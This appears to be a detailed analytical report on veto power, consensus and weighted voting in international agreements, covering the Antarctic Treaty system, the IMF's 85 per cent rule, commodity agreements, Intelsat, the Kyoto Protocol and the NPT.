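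The text is also getting out of date. According to 日本時事新聞, its liability limits match those in a 1996 agreement on shipping claims, but governments raised the shipping limits by 51 per cent in 2012 and the annex still has the old figures. A Japanese official told parliament in May that he expected the parties to discuss updating them after the annex enters into force.

Letting the annex take effect among only the states that approve it would have brought a limited benefit. In the 2024–25 season, operators from the United States, Argentina and Belgium organised 329 of the 583 voyages by members of the main industry association, or 56 per cent. The annex could have covered most of the other voyages years ago. But operators from the approving states would have faced costs that their American competitors did not, which is one argument for waiting until all the required states have approved it.

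The consultative parties can avoid the wait, because Article 9 of the Protocol allows an annex to set a faster way to approve later changes to itself. The annex on protected areas does this for management plans by treating silence as consent. A plan takes effect 90 days after the meeting unless a consultative party asks for more time or says that it cannot approve.

### Tourism and the meetings of 2025 and 2026

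Tourism has grown much faster than the rules for it. Almost 6,500 tourists visited Antarctica in the 1991–92 season, and by 2024–25 there were about 118,000 visitors, according to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2025). The Protocol's general environmental rules apply to them. Soon after 1991, five states proposed a separate annex on tourism but could not get consensus. In 2009 the United Kingdom proposed a strategic vision for tourism, but the parties agreed only to a set of non-binding principles.

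Bastmeijer and colleagues counted two measures and forty resolutions on tourism adopted between 1991 and 2023. The resolutions are not binding, and neither measure was in force in 2023. The 2004 measure on safety still needed eleven approvals, and the 2009 measure on conditions for landing passengers needed fifteen.

The parties kept working on a general framework for tourism at their 2025 meeting in Milan and again in Hiroshima in May 2026. The options in Hiroshima included an entry fee and limits on the season and on the areas open to visitors, according to the Jiji Press report *La Conférence internationale sur l’Antarctique s’achève sur de nombreux désaccords*. The parties referred the matter to a working group that operates between meetings. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, in *New Zealand reaffirms commitment to Antarctica at annual meetings* (2026), described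 this as progress. Bloom saw little more than a narrower focus for future talks.

The Hiroshima meeting also failed to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species, although its sea-ice habitat is shrinking and an international conservation body had recently classed it as endangered. The *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) says that an "overwhelming majority" of the parties supported the listing. According to GMA News, the meeting's chairman told reporters that China had "strongly opposed" the listing as premature and that Russia had sided with China.

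The parties did agree on some measures, none of them especially contentious. They created two protected areas, revised the management plans of thirteen others and, in a resolution, asked governments to share more information about their activities.

### Does consensus hold the treaty together or freeze it?

The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the claimant states and the major powers in the same treaty. The claimants insisted on a veto in 1959, so there might have been no treaty without one. Consensus may still be protecting the peace. In January 2026 American inspectors visited stations belonging to Russia, China, India and Australia, and the parties welcomed their report. At the Hiroshima meeting, Ukraine accused Russia of detaining one of its scientists on false charges, which Russia disputed, and the meeting continued. Even Bloom, who was unimpressed by the meeting's results,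 thinks the treaties "keep the peace" and that their foundation is sound.

Critics reply that the system can no longer respond to new problems. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, called the pace of decisions "dangerously slow" in its *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026). An Australian opinion piece, The Strategist's *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing* (2026), goes further and argues that China and Russia are disengaging. China submitted one formal proposal in 2024, one in 2025 and none in 2026, while Russia's total fell from three to one. These numbers are too small to show much, since the United States submitted four, then none, then four in the same years.

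The critics have better evidence in the liability annex, which still lacks the approvals it needs after 21 years, and in the two tourism measures, which in 2023 were still short of approvals after 19 and 14 years. The separate commission for Antarctic marine life, which also works by consensus, failed in October 2026 to agree on new marine reserves for the tenth year running, according to *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026). Other states share the blame with China and Russia. India blocked Türkiye, the United States had references to climate change weakened in Hiroshima, and Bloom thinks many states share responsibility for the deadlock on tourism.

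Critics and defenders of consensus both have a point, because it preserves whatever rule is already in place. It has blocked new limits on tourism, but it also protects the mining ban from any state that wants to weaken it. An environmental group that wants majority voting on penguin protection would probably oppose it on mining.

The argument about claims also supports only a narrower veto than the present rule provides. A claimant needs a veto over decisions that affect sovereignty, and an entry fee for tourists might well be one, since charging visitors raises the question of whose territory they are entering. It is harder to see how listing a penguin as a protected species would affect any state's claim. Bastmeijer and colleagues discuss exceptions to consensus in specifically defined situations. But Article IX of the treaty requires every consultative party to approve binding measures,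 so removing that requirement would take an amendment, which any of the 29 could block.

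## How does the IMF's 85 per cent rule give the United States a veto?

The United States can veto the most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), although the treaty that created the IMF does not name any state whose consent is required. These decisions need 85 per cent of all votes, and the United States holds 16.49 per cent. The other 190 members together hold 83.51 per cent, so they cannot reach 85 per cent without it.

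The IMF lends to countries that are struggling to pay for imports or service foreign debts, and monitors all its members' economic policies. Its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, dates from 1944. Each member appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head, to the Board of Governors. The governors decide the most important questions and leave daily business to an Executive Board of 25 directors, most of whom represent groups of countries.

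### How the votes add up

Each member pays the IMF a *quota*, a contribution that broadly follows the size of its economy. The IMF counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, worth about $1.30 each at the end of 2024. A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus the same number of *basic votes* as every other member. Basic votes together make up 5.502 per cent of all votes, according to the IMF.

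The latest full count of IMF votes is in the voting table published with *Appendix I. International Reserves* (2025), part of the IMF's annual report. On 30 April 2025 the United States had 831,394 of 5,041,052 votes. About 1,452 of those were basic votes, and the rest came from its quota of SDR 83 billion. Tuvalu, the smallest member, had the same number of basic votes but only 25 from its quota.

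A decision that needs 85 per cent therefore needs 4,284,895 votes. All the other members together have 4,209,658 votes, about 75,000 too few to pass it without the United States.

The United States can block a decision alone only while it holds more than 15 per cent of the votes, and its share is only about one and a half percentage points above that. If every other member's votes grew by 12 per cent and its own stayed the same, its share would fall to just under 15 per cent and it would lose the veto. It would also lose the veto if the members raised basic votes, which all 191 members share equally, from 5.5 to 15 per cent of the total. Its share would then be about 14.9 per cent.

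The American share of quotas, at 17.4 per cent, is higher than the American share of votes, and people sometimes confuse the two. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022), a briefing for members of the US Congress, for example, gives 17.43 per cent as the country's voting power.

### Which decisions need 85 per cent

The Articles set different majorities for different decisions.

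| Majority needed | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Loans, most policy decisions, choosing the managing director |
| 70 per cent of all votes | The interest rates the IMF charges and pays, suspending a member's voting rights |
| 85 per cent of all votes | Changing quotas, creating or cancelling SDRs, selling gold, changing the size of the Executive Board |
| 85 per cent of all votes, plus a majority of the governors | Expelling a member |
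| 85 per cent of all votes, plus three fifths of the members | Amending the Articles |
| Every member | Amending three protected provisions |

The United States cannot stop a loan by itself. To block a decision that needs 70 per cent of the vote, it would need help from at least three other members, because Japan and China, the next two largest, would bring its side to only 28.7 per cent.

To amend the Articles, the governors first approve a text, and the IMF then asks every member whether it accepts. The amendment binds all members, including those that rejected it, once three fifths of the members (115 of 191) with 85 per cent of the votes have accepted it.

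An amendment can be held up by either condition, the number of members accepting it or their share of the votes. In 2008 the governors approved two amendments, one raising basic votes and one widening the IMF's power to invest its money. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, each needed acceptance by 113 members. By 18 February 2011, 116 members had accepted the amendment on basic votes, but they held less than 85 per cent of the votes. The Czech Republic, with 0.38 per cent, accepted it ten days later, bringing the total to 85.04 per cent. The investment amendment had enough votes but was one member short until Gabon, with 0.08 per cent of the votes, accepted it on 16 February.

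Three provisions can change only if every member accepts: a member's right to leave the IMF, the rule that a member's quota can't be changed without its consent, and the rule that only the member itself can propose a change to its currency's official value, or par value. (Par values have been out of use since the 1970s.) Tuvalu can block a change to any of these provisions, just as the United States can. They protect a government from being locked in or made to pay more, which a government of any size might fear.

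### Blocking a decision and getting one passed

A veto gives a state the power to block decisions, which is only one kind of power. Suppose an organisation has seven members and 100 votes. One member has 17 votes, five have 14 each and one has 13. Each member either supports a proposal or does not, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible coalitions of supporters, including the empty one.

If a proposal needs 85 of the 100 votes, the members who don't support it can hold at most 15. It therefore passes only if every member supports it, or every member except one of the six smaller ones. That makes seven winning coalitions, and the largest member is in all of them because the other six have only 83 votes between them.

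At a simple majority, it takes four members to win, and any four are enough, because the three largest have only 45 votes together and the four smallest have 55. That makes 64 winning coalitions, and the member with 17 votes has the same influence as the one with 13.

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a member's voting power by counting the winning coalitions in which it is decisive, those that would lose if it left. At the 85 per cent threshold, the largest member is decisive in 7 coalitions and each of the other six in 5. The Banzhaf index divides each member's count by the total for all members, here 37, so the largest member has 18.9 per cent of the power. At a simple majority, each of the seven members is decisive in 20 coalitions and has 14.3 per cent of the power.

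The higher threshold raises the largest member's score on that index, even though the member is now decisive in 7 coalitions instead of 20. This is possible because the index only compares members with one another. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed three separate measures. A member's *power to prevent action* is the number of coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the number of winning coalitions. Its *power to initiate action* is the same number divided by the number of losing coalitions. The group's *power to act* is the share of all coalitions that win.

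| Measure | Simple majority | 85 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Group's power to act | 50% | 5.5% |
| Power to prevent action: largest member | 31% | 100% |
| Power to prevent action: each other member | 31% | 71% |
| Power to initiate action: largest member | 31% | 5.8% |
| Power to initiate action: each other member | 31% | 4.1% |

Under the higher threshold, the largest member can block any decision alone but loses most of its power to get decisions passed. The smaller members also become better at blocking, because any two of them can block a decision together, though none can alone.

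These measures treat every coalition as equally likely, which is unrealistic for governments with allies and rivals. They are still useful for comparing rules before anyone knows who will side with whom. The United States can block a change to quotas alone, but it needs members with another 68.5 per cent of the votes to pass one.

### Who else can block

Several groups of members hold more than 15 per cent of the votes between them, enough to block a decision that needs 85 per cent. The votes in the IMF's table add up to 21.6 per cent for the 20 countries that used the euro in April 2025. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands alone had 16 per cent, and Japan, China and Germany had 17.5 per cent.

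Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have 14.1 per cent of the votes, just short of the share needed to block a decision. Their group, BRICS, has admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia since 2024. The ten members together have 16.8 per cent, slightly more than the United States.

A group's veto is less reliable than a single state's because it depends on the members voting together. If the Netherlands and Spain both left the group of five European states, the remaining three would have too few votes to block. It is also harder for the euro countries to act together on the Executive Board than on the Board of Governors, where each country casts its own votes. A director on the Executive Board must cast the votes of all the countries he or she represents as a unit, and Spain shares a director with Mexico and five other Latin American countries.

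### How the threshold rose as the American share fell

When the IMF began work, most major decisions, including amendments, needed 80 per cent of the votes, so a member with more than 20 per cent could block them. The United States had about a third, well above that threshold.

The members raised the threshold in two steps. The first amendment to the Articles, in 1969, required 85 per cent for creating SDRs and for general changes to quotas. This was largely a European demand. The six members of the European Economic Community had more than 15 per cent of the votes but less than 20, so the new threshold let them block these decisions by voting together. The second amendment, in force from 1978, required 85 per cent for later amendments too. By then the American share was close to 20 per cent, and the United States would soon have lost its veto over changes to the treaty under the old 80 per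 cent rule.

In 1989 the World Bank, the IMF's sister organisation for development lending, also raised the threshold for amending its Articles from 80 to 85 per cent, as the United States accepted a smaller share to make room for Japan. In April 2026 the United States held 16.05 per cent of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm, according to the World Bank's *United States*, a page of voting data. That is about one point above the 15 per cent it must exceed to block an amendment. Its veto is narrower at the Bank than at the IMF, because an increase in the Bank's capital needs only 75 per cent.

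Members of the World Bank have another protection, which is the right to buy enough new shares to keep their proportion when the Bank increases its capital. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, argue that this lets any shareholder veto the dilution of its own vote. Bank staff and current and former directors told them in interviews that the Bank's governing bodies rarely vote. The chair listens to the discussion and states the consensus, but everybody knows how many votes each speaker has, so a veto can influence the discussion without anyone using it.

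At its current share, the United States can block a decision alone under the 85 per cent threshold. If the IMF still used 80 per cent, the United States would need an ally such as Japan or Germany. The higher threshold also made it easier for the United States to give up votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), the United States let its share fall over time so that new countries could join, which reduced its financial commitment, while protecting its veto over major policy decisions.

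### The five-year wait for Congress

In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled total quotas and moved votes towards emerging economies, especially China. An accompanying amendment required all executive directors to be elected, whereas the five largest members had previously appointed their own. The quota increases could not take effect until that amendment did.

The US administration supported the package. But as the Congressional Research Service (2014) explained, US law requires Congress to authorise any change to the American quota, and the reform could not reach 85 per cent without the United States. In practice, Congress therefore held the veto that the Treasury exercises at the IMF.

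Congress did not authorise the reform for five years, although the reform would have reduced the American share of votes only slightly. It would not have increased the country's total financial commitment, because most of the money for the larger quota would have come from a supplementary fund that the United States already backed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), opponents in Congress doubted that emerging economies supported the existing norms of the international financial institutions, and thought these countries might prefer policies less aligned with those of the United States.

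Congress finally approved the reform in December 2015, with conditions. One was that the United States press the IMF to abolish an exception, created for Greece in 2010, that allowed very large loans to countries whose debts might be unsustainable. The Executive Board abolished it in January 2016. That decision did not need 85 per cent, so the United States could not have forced it through or blocked it with its own votes, but it secured the change by using its veto over the reform.

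The reform took effect on 26 January 2016. Three months later the American voting share was 16.66 per cent, down from 16.75, according to the IMF's *Appendix IV Executive Directors and voting power* (2016). China's had risen from under 4 per cent to 6.14.

### The quota reviews since 2023

The Articles require the governors to review quotas at least every five years. The 16th review ended in December 2023 with an agreement to raise every quota by 50 per cent. Because the increase is proportional, no member's share would change, and the United States would keep its veto.

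Even so, the increase is not yet in force. It needs the consent of members with 85 per cent of all quotas, so again it cannot take effect without the United States. In October 2024 the ministers who advise the governors aimed to secure their countries' approvals by mid-November. Two years later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still "working to secure congressional approval", according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. The IMF can lend in the meantime, partly because governments that lend it money agreed to prepare transitional arrangements.

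The 85 per cent rule protects the United States as well as giving it power over other members. If those members could raise their quotas by 50 per cent while the American quota stayed the same, the American share of votes would fall below 12 per cent.

The 17th review is supposed to address how to redistribute the shares, which the 16th avoided. The IMF says the formula it uses as a guide gives a weight of 50 per cent to a country's economic output, 30 per cent to its openness to the world economy, 15 per cent to the variability of its trade and capital flows, and 5 per cent to its reserves. A further adjustment narrows the gap between large and small members. The result is not binding, and governments normally use it to divide up new quotas without changing existing ones.

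Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, a report from Boston University, calculated what would happen if the members set all quotas strictly by the formula. The American share of votes would fall to 13.99 per cent, and China's would more than double, from 6.08 to 13.84 per cent. The United States would lose its veto over decisions that need 85 per cent, and no other member would have one. Poorer countries would lose quota shares, and sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America would lose voting power.

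The report calls this outcome a "non-starter". Any change to quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can veto the reform that would remove its veto. Colodenco and her colleagues quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista on this point: "veto power is used to protect veto power." They therefore look for a formula that gives developing countries more votes, lets the United States and Europe keep their power to block, and does not give China a veto.

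Negotiations have moved slowly. The Executive Board was meant to have options for redistribution, including a new formula, ready by June 2025. In April 2025, the ministers agreed in the Diriyah Declaration that the Board should first develop general principles. The IMF (2026) set out eight principles in a policy paper, *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*, completed in April 2026.

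One of the eight principles is that quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, while avoiding "excessive change" to any member's share in a single review. That almost certainly rules out applying the formula strictly, which would change China's share by nearly eight percentage points at once. Another is that all members should carry out completed reforms in a timely manner. The 16th review makes the United States an obvious target of that principle, although it is not named. None of the eight mentions the 85 per cent threshold.

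The members also disagree about what should happen next. Brazil supports the 16th review and wants concrete progress on the 17th, but the 17th cannot advance until the 16th is approved, according to the Brazilian news report *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026). In October 2026, Bessent wanted any redistribution to follow a new formula. That would avoid the result Colodenco and her colleagues calculated, and it gives the United States a reason to refuse any redistribution until the members agree on a formula.

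### Is the veto justified?

The usual defence of the veto is that it keeps the largest contributor committed. The United States has pledged more than $180 billion to the IMF, and Congress might be less willing to authorise that much if other governments could change the IMF's basic rules over American objections. Supporters of the 16th review use this argument in Washington. Ranck and Smith's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, a briefing from the Bretton Woods Committee, an American group that supports the IMF and the World Bank, lists the preserved veto among the benefits of approving the quota increase.

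Recent events give the argument some support. President Trump withdrew the United States from 66 international bodies early in his second term, but kept it in the IMF. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* suggests that the American veto makes the IMF an attractive way to exercise influence. The article also reports that the IMF reduced its work on climate and gender under American pressure, and appointed Bessent's former chief of staff to its second-highest post. Such decisions do not need an 85 per cent majority, so the United States might have stayed even without a veto, as long as it could still get its way on the IMF's daily work.

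The main argument against the veto is that it preserves a distribution of votes that no longer matches the world economy. Colodenco and her colleagues point out that emerging and developing economies produce about 60 per cent of world output, adjusted for price differences, but have about 40 per cent of the votes. China produces over 18 per cent of output and has 6.08 per cent of the votes, slightly fewer than Japan, which produces 3.5 per cent of output. The United States is also under-represented, though by its own choice. If developing countries think that the West controls the IMF, they may be slower to ask it for help or follow its advice.

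Members that cannot change the IMF's rules can also put their money into other institutions. According to the Congressional Research Service, many observers think that China's dissatisfaction with its voting share at the IMF was one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. The bank's most important decisions need 75 per cent of the votes and China holds 26.4 per cent, so China has given itself the same kind of veto that the United States has at the IMF.

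Some American policymakers see good reasons to keep China's share low. The same report describes allegations that Chinese officials pressed World Bank staff to improve China's rating in a major publication, and says the officials blocked another report that recommended reforming China's state-owned companies. But China had only a small share of the votes at the time, so keeping its share small has not prevented this.

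The argument about contributions justifies only part of the present veto. The Articles already prevent other members from raising the American quota without American consent, and only a unanimous amendment could remove that protection. The 85 per cent rule also lets the United States block changes to everyone else's quotas, so the United States can stop China from contributing more in return for more votes, even if every other member agrees.

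## Which agreements are extended by weighted vote?

Several agreements on trade in farm and forest products end on a fixed date unless their members vote to continue them, and the largest traders have the most votes. Members of the tropical timber and sugar agreements have voted to extend them every time so far. Under the timber agreement, no member can block an extension alone if every member votes, although some pairs of members can. Extensions need no ratification. Governments have been much slower to accept amendments and successor treaties, which need a formal act from each of them.

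### The timber agreement

The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 promotes trade in tropical timber from sustainably managed forests. Its members are either *producers*, mostly tropical countries with forests, or *consumers*, which import the timber. Both groups sit on a council that runs the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO) in Yokohama.

Article 44 of the *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (UNCTAD, 2006) set a first term of ten years. The council may then extend the treaty twice, first for five years and then for three, and the treaty lapses if the council does nothing.

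Producers and consumers each have 1,000 votes as a group. Of the producers' votes, 400 are split equally among Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, 300 are divided according to each country's share of tropical forest, and 300 according to the value of its timber exports. The African producers then share their region's total equally. Each consumer gets ten votes, and the remaining consumer votes are divided according to the volume of timber each country imports. A consumer's votes can grow by at most 5 per cent from one two-year budget period to the next, so a sudden rise in imports adds votes only gradually.

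The council must first seek consensus. If that fails, an extension needs a *special vote*, which means two thirds of the votes cast by producers and 60 per cent of the votes cast by consumers. At least half of the members voting in each group must also be in favour. Abstentions do not count as votes cast.

The treaty entered into force on 7 December 2011. The council agreed the five-year extension in 2021 and the three-year extension on 27 May 2024, the latter without holding a meeting, according to ITTO (2024). The treaty now runs until 6 December 2029.

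If the members have negotiated a successor by December 2029 but it is not yet in force, Article 44(3) lets the council extend the old treaty, by another special vote, until the new one takes over. The members therefore have until that date to agree on a text, and can take longer to ratify it. An EU paper on the website EU Monitor concludes that no extension is possible beyond December 2029, which is slightly too strong given this exception.

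They may well need the extra time. The 2006 agreement took almost six years to enter into force after governments finished negotiating it in January 2006. The council had already extended the previous agreement, from 1994, to the end of 2006, and in November 2006 it adopted a further decision, ITTO's *Extension Of The International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1994* (2006). Work on the next agreement has barely begun, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), which covers environmental talks, expected the preparatory committee to first meet in November 2026.

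### A vote with real shares

ITTO's *Approved Administrative Budget for the 2026 and 2027 Financial Biennium* (2025) lists the votes for both years. The consumer members' votes are as follows.

| Consumer | Votes |
|---|---|
| China | 336 |
| European Union | 323 |
| Japan | 102 |
| United States | 82 |
| South Korea | 63 |
| United Kingdom | 22 |
| Six others | 72 |

If every consumer takes part in a council vote on an extension, the consumer side needs 600 votes to approve it. If only China votes against, the other consumers have 664 votes, which is enough. If South Korea joins China, the others have 601, which is just enough. If the United States joins China instead, the others have only 582, and the extension fails even if every producer supports it. The European Union and the United States could also block it together.

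Abstentions can give a consumer with a large share of the votes a veto. If Japan and South Korea abstain, the consumers cast only 835 votes, and the extension needs 501 of them. The other consumers voting have 499 without China, so China can block the extension alone. Any consumer can do this if it holds more than 40 per cent of the votes cast. China passes that level once other consumers with more than 160 votes between them abstain.

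An absent member has the same effect. According to Wikipedia's *International Tropical Timber Organization*, President Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the organisation. Without the American votes, China and South Korea could block an extension together. The council would redistribute those votes among the remaining consumers, but the two countries' combined share would stay roughly the same.

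Small consumers have some protection too, because an extension needs the support of at least half the members voting in each group. The EU casts the votes of all its member states together. If it counts as one member, there are twelve consumers, and the seven smallest could block an extension with only 94 votes between them, because only five consumers would be left in favour.

The producers' votes are more evenly spread. Brazil has 133 and Indonesia 100, and with Thailand and Malaysia they reach 326, a few short of the third needed to block an extension. Papua New Guinea's 39 votes would take them past it. The Latin American producers have 337 votes, so together they could block an extension, but the fourteen African producers have 291, which is too few.

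Each member's financial contribution also depends on how many votes it holds within its group. China's bill for 2026 is about $1.3 million, or 18.6 per cent of the total. A member that still hasn't paid seven months after the due date normally loses its vote until it pays. The link between votes and contributions makes the two groups hard to change. When members discussed revising the groups for the next agreement, several speakers pointed out that contributions and votes depend on them, according to IISD, the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

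### Sugar, grains and coffee

The International Sugar Agreement of 1992 had a first term of three years, to the end of 1995. Its council may extend it for up to two years at a time, with no limit on the number of extensions (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2023)511*, 2023). The council adopted the latest extension on 29 November 2024, and it runs to the end of 2026 (United Nations, *Extension of the Agreement until 31 December 2026*, 2024). Because each extension lasts at most two years, the council must have extended the agreement at least sixteen times.

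In the UK government's *International Sugar Agreement* (2019), exporters and importers vote together. An extension needs a special vote, which means two thirds of the votes cast, from at least two thirds of the members voting. One member can therefore block an extension alone only if it has more than a third of the votes cast. A group of more than a third of the members voting can also block it, however few votes they hold.

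The sugar council has found it much harder to amend the agreement than to extend it. In November 2021 it adopted amendments that needed acceptance by members holding two thirds of all votes. By 30 June 2023 only Fiji, Russia, Switzerland and the European Union had accepted them, according to the United Nations (2023). The council moved the deadline to April 2024, but too few members had accepted by then either. It then gave members until June 2026, with the amended agreement to start in January 2027. The existing agreement would have expired before that, so the council had to extend it by two years, and the EU kept paying its contribution under the old formula, according to another paper on EU Monitor.

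An extension needs two thirds of the votes cast at the council's meeting, but an amendment needs two thirds of all members' votes, so governments that never acted on an amendment delayed it.

The Grains Trade Convention of 1995 has a similar duration clause. Its first term ended in June 1998. Its council can extend it by special vote for up to two years at a time, and has done so ever since. Members' votes broadly reflect their shares of the world grain trade.

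The 2007 coffee agreement can be extended for at most eight years in total. It was due to expire on 1 February 2026, and the council decided in March 2025 to extend it. Under the clause in the International Coffee Council's *Extension of the International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2025), a member that does not accept an extension must give written notice before the extension begins, and a government that does nothing stays in the agreement. This avoids the problem that held up the sugar amendments and still lets a member leave if it loses the vote.

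The timber agreement has no such opt-out, but any member may withdraw on 90 days' notice, so an extension commits a dissenting member to very little. Members' obligations are light in any case. These agreements mostly pay for a small organisation that collects statistics, funds projects and holds meetings, and the timber agreement states that nothing in it authorises restrictions on the timber trade. Their record shows that weighted voting can keep a treaty going for decades, but it is weaker evidence about a treaty that stops a powerful state from doing something it badly wants to do.

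### Intelsat and a temporary American veto

Intelsat had more at stake. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in August 1964 to own and run a worldwide communications satellite system. Comsat, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes the voting rules and how the governments came to agree on them.

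Under the interim 1964 agreement, each member's votes matched its investment, which depended on how much it was likely to use the satellites. The founders estimated likely use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including domestic calls helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes. Members that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83 per cent of its original size, or 50.6 per cent of all votes, which was always enough to block a decision. (Forethought puts the starting share at 60.1 per cent, but that could have fallen to 49.9 per cent, below the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent that it also reports.)

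The United States could not take the most important decisions alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, it needed the support of other members with a further 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree.

The Europeans could block decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches for only 60 days. If there was still no agreement by then, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, and the United States could go ahead with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan. If later members had taken up their full 17 per cent, those three countries' combined share would have shrunk to about 7.1 per cent, and the United States would have needed one more supporter. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

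Negotiations on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and the agreement came into force in February 1973. It created an assembly in which every state had one vote, and a board of governors with weighted votes to run the system. Under Article IX of the agreement, INTELSAT (1971), no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the board's votes, however much their country used the satellites. The other governors shared any excess equally.

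If the board could not agree unanimously, either four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held, could adopt a substantive decision. The second route removed the American veto. On a board of 20, for example, 17 governors could overrule the United States and two allies.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
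| US share of votes | About 61%, never below half | At most 40% |
| Support the US needed to pass an important decision | Another 12.5% of votes, sometimes 8.5% | At least three other governors with another 26.7% of votes |
| Support the US needed to block one | None | Three other governors |
| Manager of the system | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |

The figures in the last column are based on the United States having the full 40 per cent. With a smaller share, it would have needed more votes from others to pass a decision.

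The United States accepted a weaker position because the interim agreement required it to convene talks on a permanent agreement, which had to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union and let every party help decide policy. This requirement was largely a concession to the Europeans, who had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. Everybody expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans had reason to think they would get better terms later. American negotiators expected this too, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

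They gave up later influence for speed and early control. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, and the US government wanted a quick success. It also wanted Intelsat running before new transatlantic cables reduced the demand for satellites. It cared most about an early decision, the choice of satellite. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth, because they worked with cheaper ground stations and could serve developing countries as well as the busy routes to Europe. Intelsat adopted them, launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, so the system was already working when the United States lost its veto.

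The United States lost much of its formal voting power, but the loss mattered less to it than it would have in 1964. The bargain also depended on the expectation that the American lead would shrink. A state that expects its lead to grow would have less reason to promise to accept a weaker vote later, since it could hope for better terms by waiting.

### Renewing the IMF's credit lines

Under the IMF's New Arrangements to Borrow, about 40 members and institutions provide fixed-term credit lines, which the IMF can use if its ordinary resources run short. Since the arrangements doubled in size in January 2021, the American commitment has been about SDR 56 billion of the SDR 361 billion total, or 15.6 per cent.

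That share gives the United States a veto over using the money, because participants with 85 per cent of the total commitments must agree before the IMF can draw on them. Amending the arrangements during their term also needs 85 per cent. But under the decision that governs the arrangements, the IMF's Executive Board can renew them by an ordinary majority of the votes cast. The United States has about a sixth of the votes there, so it cannot stop a renewal alone. The Board can also change the terms when it renews the arrangements, without the 85 per cent needed at other times.

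Each lender can instead leave by giving notice, at least six months before the current term ends, that it will not take part in the next one. If it gives no notice, its credit line continues. The United States could therefore withdraw its own money without ending the arrangements for the other lenders, but it would lose its veto over how the IMF used the remaining money.

### The Kyoto Protocol's second period

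The Kyoto Protocol has no end date, but its first emissions targets covered only 2008 to 2012. The parties needed an amendment to set new targets and could not continue the old ones by a vote. Three quarters of the parties had to accept the amendment, and it bound only those that did.

The parties adopted the amendment in Doha on 8 December 2012. It set targets for 1 January 2013 to 31 December 2020 and needed acceptance by 144 of the protocol's 192 parties. The 144th acceptance arrived on 2 October 2020, and the amendment entered into force 90 days later, on 31 December, the last day of the period it covered.

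No state could veto the Doha amendment's entry into force. It was late because it needed so many acceptances, and most of the countries whose acceptance counted had no targets and little reason to hurry. A small island state's acceptance counted as much as Germany's. If the Doha conference could have extended the targets by its own decision, as the 1995 NPT conference extended that treaty, there would have been no eight-year wait.

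The delay did limited harm, because the European Union and several other parties worked towards their targets without waiting for the amendment to become binding. The larger problem was that several large emitters had no target for the second period. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but withheld the written consent that a new target required. The United States had never ratified the protocol, and China and India had no targets in either period.

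A binding vote might not have kept the reluctant countries in, because the protocol allowed any party to leave on a year's notice. Canada had given notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a week after the Doha conference ended.

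## How are the designated states chosen, and can the list change?

When a treaty names its designated states, or defines them by a past date, the list is very hard to change. If a body periodically reapplies a test instead, the list can follow changes in the world, but somebody has to interpret the test, and politics has influenced the result at both the IAEA and the International Labour Organization (ILO). Abolishing a privileged class is even harder, because its members usually have to consent.

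### The NPT's cut-off date

China was the last state to qualify as a nuclear-weapon State, with its first test in October 1964. The cut-off date of 1 January 1967 had already passed when the NPT opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could qualify by rushing a test while others were deciding whether to sign.

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea first tested weapons in 1998 and 2006. Most experts believe that Israel has nuclear weapons too. None of the four can become a nuclear-weapon State under the treaty. India could join only as a non-nuclear state, which would mean giving up its weapons. Changing the treaty's cut-off date would require an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon States could veto.

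Disarming does not change a state's status under the definition either. If the United Kingdom dismantled all its warheads, it would still be a nuclear-weapon State under the NPT and keep its veto over amendments.

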